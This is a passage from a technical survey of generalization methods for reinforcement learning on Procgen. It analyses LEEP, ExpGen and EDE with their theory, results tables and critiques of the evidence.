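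$$\hat J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J_{M_i}(\pi_i) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)}\right]$$

The first term is the average return of the members, each in its own environment. The second penalizes their divergence from $\pi$, averaged over the states each member visits. Therefore, if the members do well and the combined policy stays close enough to all of them, it must also do well.

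The proof has three steps:

1. A standard identity expresses the difference in return between $\pi_i$ and $\pi$ as a sum over the states that $\pi_i$ visits. At each state, it compares the actions of the two policies by the return that would follow if $\pi$ took over afterwards. The sum contributes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. No return can be larger in size than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The difference at each state is therefore at most twice this value times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities.
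3. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Substituting this gives the bound.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the penalty is about 14,000 times the mean root divergence, while the return cannot exceed 100. If one policy goes left with probability 0.505 and the other with probability 0.5 at every state, the penalty is already 100. For the four members at the junction above, it would be about 8,600. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a reward of 10, as in the maze example, the factor rises from 14,000 to 14 million. The bound is therefore informative only when the policies are nearly identical. Ghosh and colleagues say they wanted a simple bound rather than the tightest possible one.

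### From the bound to a training objective

Proposition 6.2 shows that a loose bound can still lead to the best policy. It concerns any rule $f$ for combining policies that returns $\pi$ when all the members are equal to $\pi$. Averaging and the normalized maximum both qualify. Choose the members jointly to maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J_{M_i}(\pi_i) - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, f(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n))}\right]$$

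If $\alpha$ is at least $\sqrt{2}\,r_{\max}/\left((1-\gamma)^2 n\right)$, the resulting combined policy is an optimal memoryless policy for the empirical epistemic POMDP.

To see why, let $\pi'$ be the best single memoryless policy for the $n$ environments together. If every member were equal to $\pi'$, the penalty would be zero and the objective would equal $\hat J(\pi')$, so the maximum of the objective is at least $\hat J(\pi')$. By Proposition 6.1, the combined policy of the members that reach this maximum has a return at least as high as the objective, and therefore at least $\hat J(\pi')$. The argument holds even though the bound can be loose, because the bound is exact when all the members are the same.

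This solves the earlier problem with two ways to switch, where members trained separately would never learn to stay. A large enough penalty would make them agree on a single policy, and the best policy they can share is to stay.

LEEP does not meet these conditions. With four members, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the proposition requires $\alpha$ to be at least about 3,500, but the main experiments used 1. LEEP also penalizes the KL divergence itself rather than its square root. When a member departs slightly from the others, its return can rise in proportion to the size of the departure, while the KL divergence rises only with the square. Small departures can therefore gain more return than they lose to the penalty, however large $\alpha$ is, whereas a large enough penalty on the root prevents them. LEEP's updates also count only the divergence at the current step, not how an action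 will affect divergence later in the episode, a shortcut that tends to work better in practice. The two propositions give a reason to link the members, but they do not guarantee that LEEP finds the best policy, even for its own samples of levels.

### Results on four Procgen games

Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on the easy versions of four games, using 200 training levels, four ensemble members and five random seeds. Both methods had the same total amount of play, so each LEEP member had only a quarter as much as the PPO agent. Each member still made as many PPO updates as that agent, using smaller batches. These were the returns on the full distribution of levels after 25 million steps:

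| Game | PPO | PPO with a recurrent level encoder | LEEP without the penalty | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 5.25 ± 0.5 | 5.78 | 6.53 ± 0.12 |
| Heist | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 3.3 | 3.73 ± 0.45 |
| BigFish | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 2.74 ± 1.1 | 1.57 | 4.16 ± 0.42 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 ± 0.33 | 1.57 ± 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

LEEP was clearly ahead on Maze and Heist, while its small lead on BigFish was well within the variation between runs. The two methods were level on Dodgeball at this point, but LEEP had a higher test return by the end of training, at 50 million steps. Ghosh and colleagues therefore report gains on three games and a tie on BigFish, where LEEP's results varied less between seeds.

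The gain on Maze looks larger on Cobbe and colleagues' rescaled measure, where 0 corresponds to the 5 points an agent can score without seeing the image. PPO scores 0.02 on that scale and LEEP scores 0.31, so PPO had learned almost nothing that helped it on new mazes, and LEEP was still far from solving them. These 2021 results cover four of Procgen's 16 games, and other researchers have since run LEEP on all 16.

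LEEP's training returns were equal to PPO's or higher, and its generalization gap was smaller. Some of its advantage on new levels may therefore come from learning the training levels better. The difference was especially clear when the agents trained on only 50 mazes. PPO then did worse on the full distribution than a policy that moves at random, but LEEP did not. A memorized route can be worse than random movement if it repeatedly sends the mouse into a wall.

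### Which parts of LEEP help

The column for LEEP without the penalty helps separate the effect of having several policies from the effect of linking them through the penalty. On Maze and Heist, about half of the improvement over PPO appears without the penalty. On BigFish and Dodgeball, the ensemble without the penalty scored less than half as much as PPO, probably because each policy had so little experience. In these two games, the penalty seems to have mainly made up for the loss from dividing the experience among four policies, perhaps by letting them pick up skills from one another, as the task policies do in Distral.

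Sharing skills is unlikely to fully explain LEEP's improvement on new levels. In further tests on Maze and Heist, Ghosh and colleagues found that Distral learned the training levels faster but did not improve performance on new levels as LEEP did. LEEP's test returns were also lower when they replaced the maximum with an average. The propositions allow either rule, so the main evidence for the maximum is this experiment, which covers only two games.

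The weight of the penalty matters as well. Rahme's thesis, *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, gives test returns for a range of values:

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.73 | 3.4 | 2.35 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 5.94 | 3.2 | 2.85 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 6.54 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 3.15 | 1.21 | 1.64 |

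The thesis describes performance as roughly consistent for weights between 0.1 and 10, which seems generous because the return on Dodgeball more than doubles between 0.1 and 1. A weight of 100 lowered the scores on Maze, Heist and BigFish, even though it is still far too small for Proposition 6.2 to apply. Members that have to stay very close to one another may struggle to learn anything new. The proposition doesn't account for this difficulty because it is about the best possible solution.

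Adding members also raised test returns on Maze, from 5.11 with one member to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. Each member received the same number of updates regardless of ensemble size, so larger ensembles needed more computation in total. The researchers trained each member on its own graphics processor and could not fit more than four without a large slowdown. A run of 50 million steps took about five hours on four processors.

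The experiment with a recurrent level encoder tests whether adding memory to PPO would be enough. The encoder learns to predict the current training level from the episode so far, and PPO receives the encoder's internal summary as an extra input. The encoder identified the training level more than 99% of the time, but the agent did no better than ordinary PPO on new levels. As in the guessing game, training did not reward the agent for using memory. Memory can help only if training includes the kind of uncertainty the agent will face in the test.

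LEEP provides some of that uncertainty, but its policies have no memory, so they can spread probability across several routes but cannot rule out one that has just failed. They also choose a new action at every time step, which is harmless in the guessing game but can make a mouse turn back halfway. If the members' disagreement made both directions equally likely throughout a 20-cell corridor, a mouse starting at a closed end would need about 400 moves on average to get out, compared with 20 if it kept going in one direction.

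## ExpGen: exploring when the ensemble disagrees

When an agent is unsure, it could follow a policy that is good at exploring instead of moving at random. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExpGen, a method based on this idea. ExpGen trains an ensemble of policies to earn reward, plus one more policy that only explores. At test time, the agent follows the ensemble when enough members agree and the exploration policy when they don't.

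### A policy that only explores

The explorer is trained to spread its time as evenly as possible over the states it can reach, which is called maximum-entropy exploration. If $d(s)$ is the share of an episode that the explorer spends in state $s$, the objective is to maximize the entropy $H(d)$. In a maze with 50 reachable cells, the entropy is highest when the explorer spends a fiftieth of its time in each cell.

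Counting visits is impractical when states are images, so Zisselman and colleagues estimate the entropy from the distances between images. The explorer's reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \ln\left\lVert x_t - x_t^{(k)} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current image, shrunk to 21×21 pixels, and $x_t^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the earlier images from the same episode. ExpGen uses $k = 2$. The reward is high when the current image differs from almost everything the agent has seen in the episode, and low when the mouse keeps returning to the same places. PPO can maximize it like any other reward. The explorer also has a recurrent memory to keep track of where it has been.

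Reaching the cheese ends the episode and cuts off the exploration reward, so the explorer learns to avoid the cheese. In Maze, the explorer earned over 90% as much exploration reward as a hand-written policy that follows the right-hand wall.

The explorer's skill carried over to new levels better than the skill of a policy trained for the game's reward. These are the generalization gaps after training on 200 levels, as percentages of the training score:

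| Game | Trained to explore | Trained for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The explorer had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja.

The two columns measure different kinds of score, which may exaggerate the contrast. A mouse that never finds the cheese loses all 10 points, while an explorer that misses one branch of the maze loses only part of its reward. The 1.7% gap also looks lucky, because when Zisselman and colleagues later compared values of $k$ in Maze, the explorer's gap was 7.7% for $k = 2$ and between 12.7% and 19.7% for the others. The largest of these is still about half of 38.8%.

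Their explanation is that the explorer learns nothing about where the rewards are, so it cannot memorize their locations. This fits Bertran and colleagues' bound, in which the gap shrinks as the policy depends less on the particular training levels. It is an open question why the explorer also copes with new arrangements of walls. One possible answer is that a single rule about nearby walls, like the wall follower's, works in many mazes, while the shortest route to the cheese is different in each.

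### Why ignoring appearance is not enough

Many earlier methods try to improve generalization by making the policy invariant to irrelevant details, such as the background. This helps in BigFish, where the colours of the fish don't matter. In Maze, however, the agent has to use the layout to find the route, and the layout also reveals which level it is playing.

Zisselman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze whose walls and cheese are hidden, so the agent sees only its own position. This removes nearly everything that distinguishes the levels. But an agent with memory can still try to move, notice where it gets stuck, work out which training maze it is in and follow the route it has memorized.

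A recurrent agent trained on 128 mazes with hidden layouts solved 85% of them, but on new mazes it never did better than the random policy it started with. The agent memorized the training mazes even though it couldn't see their layouts, and it did not learn a general way to search.

The experiment covers only one kind of agent, but the results on ordinary mazes support the same conclusion. IDAAC, a leading method based on invariance, scored 5.6 on new mazes, the same as PPO. In BigFish, it scored 18.5 compared with PPO's 2.9.

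### Voting, then exploring

The ensemble has ten policies without memory. PPO trains each of them for reward, without LEEP's penalty for diverging from the others. At test time, ExpGen works as follows:

1. Each policy draws an action at random from its own probabilities.
2. If enough policies choose the same action, the agent takes it. In Maze, six votes are enough.
3. Otherwise, the explorer controls the agent for a random number of steps.
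4. The ensemble votes again.

The explorer takes a random number of steps because a fixed number could trap the agent in a loop. Suppose the ensemble disagrees at a junction and the explorer moves the mouse to the next cell. If the ensemble agrees there that the mouse should turn back, the mouse returns to the junction and the same thing can happen again. The policies in the ensemble have no memory, so they can't detect the repetition.

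ExpGen draws the number of exploring steps from a geometric distribution with parameter 0.5. This gives one step with probability 1/2, two with 1/4, three with 1/8 and so on, averaging two. If the mouse needs five exploring steps in a row to get clear of the cells where the ensemble sends it back, each attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of being long enough, so it will eventually escape, whereas it might never do so with a fixed two steps.

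The vote is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose all ten policies give left and right equal probability. Their mutual information is zero, but their sampled votes would still split five to five about 25% of the time, which would start the explorer in Maze. With Heist's threshold of eight votes, the explorer would start 89% of the time.

Votes can also split between actions that do the same thing. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that only 4 to 11 of the 15 actions have distinct effects in each of eight Procgen games. In PPO agents trained on Heist, about a third of the policy's entropy came from spreading probability over equivalent actions. If ExpGen counts equivalent actions as different votes, it may explore even when the actions chosen by all the policies have the same effect.

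A more serious problem is that the explorer would not take over if all ten policies had learned to go to the upper right corner instead of the cheese.

### Results on 16 games

Zisselman and colleagues trained agents on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game and tested them on random levels. They also combined ExpGen with IDAAC by using IDAAC instead of PPO to train the ensemble. The scores are averages over 10 runs, and the second column gives the number of votes out of ten that ExpGen needs to follow the ensemble:

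| Game | Votes needed | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| BigFish | 8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Maze | 6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Jumper | 4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 2 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Plunder | 2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| CaveFlyer | 2 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
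| Chaser | 2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Climber | 2 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Ninja | 2 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| StarPilot | 1 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| FruitBot | 1 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| BossFight | 1 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| CoinRun | 1 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Leaper | 1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

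ExpGen's gains on Maze and Heist are large. Both games give 10 points for success and nothing otherwise, so average scores convert directly to success rates. ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels, where the agent must collect keys to reach a gem. On Cobbe and colleagues' rescaled measure, the Maze scores are 0.12 for PPO, 0.32 for LEEP and 0.66 for ExpGen.

On held-out Heist levels, PPO does no better than choosing actions at random. Keshari found that a policy choosing all 15 actions with equal probability solves about 32% of these levels. PPO agents trained for 25 million steps solved 30%, although they solved 69% of the training levels. Other agents, trained for 8 million steps, solved 29% when they sampled their actions but only about 5% when they always took the most probable one, probably because an agent that always makes the same choice keeps repeating its mistakes,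 as in the guessing game.

Elsewhere the results are mixed. ExpGen trailed PPO on Plunder and Leaper, tied on FruitBot and was only slightly ahead on several other games. On Plunder, IDAAC scored about four times as much as ExpGen. Every method did badly on Dodgeball. The best score there was 4.2 out of a possible 19, from the data-augmentation method UCB-DrAC. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that Dodgeball may need a completely different approach.

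The vote thresholds help explain this pattern. When one vote is enough, the ensemble always meets the threshold, so the explorer never runs. When two are enough, it rarely runs, because even if all ten policies chose uniformly among 15 actions, at least two would agree 98% of the time. On the 12 of 16 games with these thresholds, ExpGen is essentially an ensemble of ordinary policies, so its gain on StarPilot and its loss on Leaper must come from something other than exploration. The experiment therefore supports exploring when the ensemble disagrees in only a few games. In most of the others, the best setting avoided exploration.

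Combining ExpGen with IDAAC gave the best overall results. The combined method kept most of ExpGen's advantage on Maze and Heist, as well as IDAAC's advantage on games such as BigFish and Plunder. Zisselman and colleagues estimate that, across all the games, a run of the combined method has a 60% probability of beating a run of IDAAC alone.

### LEEP's low scores

Zisselman and colleagues write that ExpGen substantially outperforms LEEP on all games, but on Leaper, LEEP averaged higher (4.4 versus 4.0). ExpGen's scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 1.7) that this difference means little.

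LEEP also did far worse than PPO on StarPilot, BossFight and Miner, mainly because its policies had barely learned these games, not because they generalized poorly. They scored just 5.3, 0.3 and 1.9 on the training levels. On new Miner levels, LEEP scored 1.1, about the same as the 1.2 that Keshari measured for random play.

One possible cause is too little training, since LEEP's four policies share the 25 million steps in the original setup, while each of ExpGen's ten policies gets the full 25 million. Zisselman and colleagues also compared the methods after 50 million steps on ten games, including these:

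| Game | LEEP, training levels | LEEP, new levels | PPO, new levels | ExpGen, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.84 | 6.78 | 5.78 | 8.33 |
| Heist | 6.86 | 4.42 | 2.54 | 6.91 |
| Dodgeball | 6.22 | 4.58 | 3.71 | 3.84 |
| Climber | 4.6 | 2.6 | 6.14 | 6.29 |
| Miner | 1.9 | 0.8 | 8.76 | 9.48 |

More training helped LEEP on Dodgeball, raising its test score from 1.9 to 4.6, above ExpGen's. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' finding that LEEP pulled ahead of PPO on Dodgeball late in training. But on Miner, doubling the training made no difference to LEEP's training score. The longer comparison did not include StarPilot or BossFight.

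Another possibility is that the rerun did not reproduce LEEP properly. Zisselman and colleagues used the original code and corresponded with Ghosh and colleagues about the settings, but in some games they could not reproduce the exact results of LEEP or IDAAC and used the published scores instead. LEEP's scores in the ExpGen table are at least as high as the original ones on all four games that Ghosh and colleagues tested, so the code does not seem generally broken. But there were no original scores for StarPilot, BossFight or Miner to check against.

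The penalty may also be too strong for some games. Ghosh and colleagues chose its weight using Maze alone, and a weight that works there could keep the policies from learning anything in Miner. Testing several weights on Miner would help settle this. Until then, LEEP's low scores on these three games are stronger evidence against using its standard settings across games than against its basic idea.

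### What the explorer adds

ExpGen uses much more training than PPO, 275 million steps in total, because it trains ten policies and an explorer for 25 million steps each. Zisselman and colleagues argue that the extra training doesn't explain ExpGen's better results, because IDAAC stopped improving on new levels of Maze and Jumper after about 25 million steps, even when they trained it for 100 million.

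A more direct test is to keep the ensemble and replace the explorer with random actions. This gave the following scores on new mazes:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO with memory | 5.4 |
| PPO | 5.6 |
| Ensemble, random actions when it disagrees | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 8.2 |

In Maze, the ensemble with random actions improved on PPO by 0.6 points, and using the explorer instead added another 2.0. Most of the gain therefore comes from how the agent explores, since knowing when it is uncertain is of limited use if it then wanders back and forth.

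Ensemble size mattered little in Maze. ExpGen scored 8.02 with four policies, 8.15 with six, 8.00 with eight and 8.22 with ten. Zisselman and colleagues describe this as an improvement for larger ensembles, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Four policies would have been almost as good and would have taken much less compute to train.

They also tried to do without the ensemble by training a single policy on a mixture of the two rewards:

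$$r_{\text{total}} = \beta\, r_{\text{explore}} + (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{game}}$$

They tested five values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 with several discount factors. The best combination, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, did better than PPO on new mazes but worse than ExpGen. The two rewards conflict because finding the cheese ends the exploration. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the reward for cheese five steps away is discounted to about 3% of its value, so a low discount factor may help by making the mouse explore until the cheese is close. ExpGen avoids the conflict by using separate policies for exploring and for reaching the cheese.

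### When a wrong action is permanent

A wrong turn in Maze only wastes time, so the game suits exploration when the agent is uncertain. Zisselman and colleagues warn that a wrong action in other domains can lead to disaster, and that exploration at test time should be hedged in those cases.

As in the earlier example of staying or switching, a rare but large loss can outweigh a likely gain. The ensemble's vote doesn't estimate the probability of such a loss. The policies could split their vote because there are several safe routes or because one route leads off a cliff.

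The explorer learns some caution as a side effect of its training. In games where dying ends the episode, it learns to avoid dying because that would end its reward. It has no reason to avoid damage that lets the episode continue. A household robot trained this way might even earn more exploration reward by knocking over a shelf, because the room would then look very different.

Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding an ensemble of advantage functions, which estimate how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The agent would then avoid actions that the ensemble consistently rates as bad. They did not test this, and the estimates may be unreliable in the situations where the policies disagree, because both would be learned from the same training levels. If every estimate wrongly rates an action as harmless because the hazard is new, the ensemble would not stop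 the agent from taking it. Where mistakes are permanent, the agent may do better to stop or ask for help.

### Maze and Heist since 2023

Some of the same researchers later applied the idea to learning from people. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 successful human games from 200 levels each of Maze and Heist. Some players saw the whole level, while the "blindfolded" players saw only the area around the agent and had to search. The researchers then trained networks with memory to imitate each group. All the networks saw the full image, so they differed in the behaviour they copied.

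Both networks came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the network that copied blindfolded players kept improving, while the other overfitted and got slightly worse. The blindfolded players took an average of 52 steps to solve a maze, compared with 29 for the other players, so their games contained more data. But in Maze, giving the other network enough extra games to match the number of steps did not stop it from overfitting.

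Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far the imitator falls short of the best policy for each task. One of its terms grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{m}}$$

where $I$ is the amount of information about the task that the demonstrator uses and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. A blindfold reduces $I$, so it can help in the same way as adding more levels. It can also make the demonstrator less effective, and the bound includes a separate cost for that. In a robot experiment, the researchers added noise to the demonstrators' view instead of hiding part of it. Moderate noise helped the robot insert pegs with new shapes, while very heavy noise made the demonstrators fail often and removed much of the benefit.

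Agents can also explore during training. *Explore-Go* (2024) starts each training episode with a period of pure exploration, then trains the agent from wherever it ends up. On Procgen, it appeared to beat PPO only on BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, so it did not improve on earlier results for Maze or Heist. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that improved results on new levels of several other environments, including a small world of four connected rooms. In that world, simply making a standard agent explore more was less effective, apparently because its estimates of future reward were less accurate.

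For agents trained by RL on 200 easy levels, none of this later work reports a higher score than ExpGen's 8.3 on Maze or 7.4 on Heist. The 2025 imitation results are not directly comparable because they rely on thousands of human demonstrations. ExpGen still fails on about one new maze in six and one new Heist level in four.

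## EDE: using uncertainty to explore during training

A mouse that always starts in the same place learns one good route through a maze and then has no reason to visit the rest of it. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such limited exploration hurts agents on new levels, because a place that is useless in one level may be on the best route in another. Their method, EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), explores during training, unlike ExpGen, which explores at test time. EDE favours actions whose results the members of its ensemble predict differently.

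### Exploring a small grid

Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea in a 5×5 grid. Each move gives a reward of −0.04, except the move that reaches the goal in one corner, which gives 2 and ends the episode. In training, the agent always starts in a neighbouring corner, four moves from the goal. The test differs only in that the agent starts in the opposite corner, eight moves away. The best possible return is 1.88 in training and 1.72 in the test. An agent that never finds the goal gets −10, because the episode stops after 250 steps.

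The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each cell and stores the estimates in a table. Without a neural network, poor handling of images cannot explain a failure. The main comparison was between two exploration rules:

- **ε-greedy** takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.
- **Upper confidence bound (UCB)** adds a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried:

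$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\left[Q(s,a') + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(s,a')}}\right]$$

Here $t$ counts all the steps so far, and $N(s,a')$ counts the agent's earlier tries of $a'$ in cell $s$.

Jiang and colleagues tried ten values each of ε and $c$, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per value. With both rules, the agent quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the test start, UCB also reliably produced the best route, while ε-greedy did much worse, even with the best ε of 0.9, and its results varied widely between runs. With the best $c$, 45, an action that the agent has taken 1,000 times by step 100,000 still has a bonus of about 4.8, more than twice the reward at the goal. The agent therefore keeps trying every action long after it has solved the training task.

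Exploration helped, but so did learning from whole episodes instead of single steps. Two methods that do this beat ε-greedy, although neither matched UCB.

In this experiment, the agent could have visited the test starting cell during training. But the images in a new Procgen level may never appear in training, however much the agent explores. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that exploration can still help then, by breaking misleading correlations. In their example, an agent must reach the centre of a cross, and the background colour depends on which arm it starts from. On the shortest routes, colour alone predicts the right move. A PPO agent learned all four training levels perfectly but failed when the background had a new colour. An agent that practised from every arm with every colour did much better.

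Exploration can only break correlations that don't always hold in the training levels, so it would not help a mouse trained only in mazes where the cheese is in the same corner.

### How EDE chooses actions

Counting visits is of little use in Procgen because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. EDE uses disagreement between predicted returns instead:

1. **Predict a distribution of returns.** EDE builds on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts 200 quantiles of the return for each action instead of one average. For the 90% quantile, the training loss makes an underestimate nine times as costly as an overestimate of the same size. The prediction therefore settles where 90% of returns fall below it.
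2. **Make several predictions.** Five small output networks, or heads, share one network that processes the image. The heads start from different random weights and train on different random batches of past play. One randomly chosen head adjusts the shared network at each update, so that the shared part does not learn faster than the heads.
3. **Split the uncertainty.** EDE measures how much the heads disagree about each quantile, and separately how widely the average quantiles are spread.
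4. **Add a bonus.** EDE adds the disagreement to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total.

Let $\theta_{ij}$ be head $i$'s prediction of quantile $j$ for a given state and action, with $M$ heads and $N$ quantiles. Let $\bar\theta_j$ be the average of quantile $j$ over the heads, and $Q$ the average of all the predictions. The two parts of the uncertainty are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{ij} - \bar\theta_j\right)^2, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\bar\theta_j - Q\right)^2$$

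Together they equal the variance of all the predictions. Here are three cases with two heads and two quantiles:

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Average return $Q$ | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| (0, 0) | (10, 10) | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| (0, 8) | (2, 10) | 5 | 1 | 16 |

In the top row, every head predicts that the return could be 0 or 10, so trying the action again would teach the agent little. In the middle row, each head predicts a different return with certainty, and more experience could show which prediction is closest. Aleatoric uncertainty matters even though Procgen's transitions are deterministic, because two levels can look the same at some moment and then develop differently, so the same image can lead to different returns.

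During training, the agent takes the action

$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\left[Q(s,a') + \varphi\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a')\right]$$

EDE collects data with 64 parallel copies of the agent, each with its own weight on the bonus. Copy $k$, numbered from 0 to 63, uses the weight $\varphi\lambda^{1+\alpha k/63}$ in place of $\varphi$. With the published settings ($\varphi = 30$, $\lambda = 0.6$, $\alpha = 7$), the weights range from 18 down to about 0.5. Some copies therefore keep exploring after the agent has learned to play the training levels well.

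### Results on Procgen and Crafter

Jiang and colleagues trained EDE on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, with five runs per game. Its median normalized score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN. On the mean, EDE was about level with IDAAC. The comparison may favour IDAAC, which had settings tuned for each game, while EDE's were tuned on BigFish alone. The results differ enormously between games:

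| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels | IDAAC, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 37.0 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 3.2 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Chaser | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
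| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

EDE does best on games where ExpGen does badly, and vice versa. On Dodgeball, EDE scored 13.3 and ExpGen scored 2.9, but on Maze, EDE scored 3.4 and ExpGen scored 8.3.

EDE barely learned Miner or Chaser. On Heist it matched PPO in training, but on new levels it scored less than half as much as an agent that moves at random. This is probably because EDE repeats its mistakes, like the DQN in the guessing game.

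The successes are also weaker evidence about generalization than they appear. On BigFish, the generalization gap is 5.4 points for EDE and 5.5 for PPO, so EDE's lead on new levels is about as large as its lead on the training levels. Exploration may have helped there mainly by making the agent better at the game. In the grid, both exploration rules solved the training task, so the benefit was specific to new situations.

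Crafter is a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, so it tests learning across many worlds without a separate set of held-out levels. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow (the DQN variant it builds on), 4.6% for PPO and 10.0% for DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game. A specialized network called LSTM-SPCNN scored 12.1%. Jiang and colleagues credit the improvement over Rainbow largely to exploration, but they also changed the batch size, how the agent samples past play and how it predicts returns.

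### Total uncertainty and other explanations

To test whether the split matters, Jiang and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for total uncertainty instead of the epistemic part alone. It did significantly worse on both training and new levels. One would expect this if the agent kept returning to situations like the top row of the table, where the outcome is unpredictable but there is little left to learn. Adding a disagreement bonus to an ensemble of ordinary DQNs, which do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, also made it perform worse than a single DQN.

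Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their paper that their estimate of epistemic uncertainty is biased and may include some aleatoric uncertainty. They also warn that too much exploration hurts performance both during training and on new levels.

Later work supports that warning. In their four-room world, Weltevrede and colleagues also tested EDE's parallel copies with different exploration weights, using a bonus based on visit counts. This agent explored more than one using Explore-Go but did worse on new levels. Its value estimates were inaccurate, as were those of the standard agent that explored more. The estimate for one action depends on estimates for the actions that follow, and an exploring agent may move on before trying those.

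Better value estimates may also explain part of EDE's success. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports substantial gains over PPO on BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot from a method that stabilizes value learning without trying to improve exploration. These are the three games in which EDE gained most over PPO.

Ensemble disagreement can also help prepare agents for new reward functions. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots without reward, using disagreement about future values to decide which behaviour to practise. When later given a reward function, the robots performed well with less training data than robots trained using other exploration methods. The robots' bodies and surroundings stayed the same, so the study did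 not test them on new levels.

### Exploration bonuses and alarms

EDE's scores show that its uncertainty estimate helped collect useful training data, but not that the estimate would rise on an unfamiliar level and could be used as a warning. Using it as a warning is harder, because errors may go uncorrected at test time. During training, if the estimate for an action is too high, the agent tries the action, and the resulting data can correct the error. A warning also needs a threshold that works across levels, whereas an exploration bonus only has to make some useful actions more attractive than their alternatives.

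The heads could also agree in an unfamiliar situation because they all use the same image network. If that network represents a new hazard as something familiar, they may all predict the same high return. A direct test of $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ as a warning signal would compare its values on familiar and unfamiliar levels and check whether high values come before mistakes.

### When ensemble members learn from one another's data

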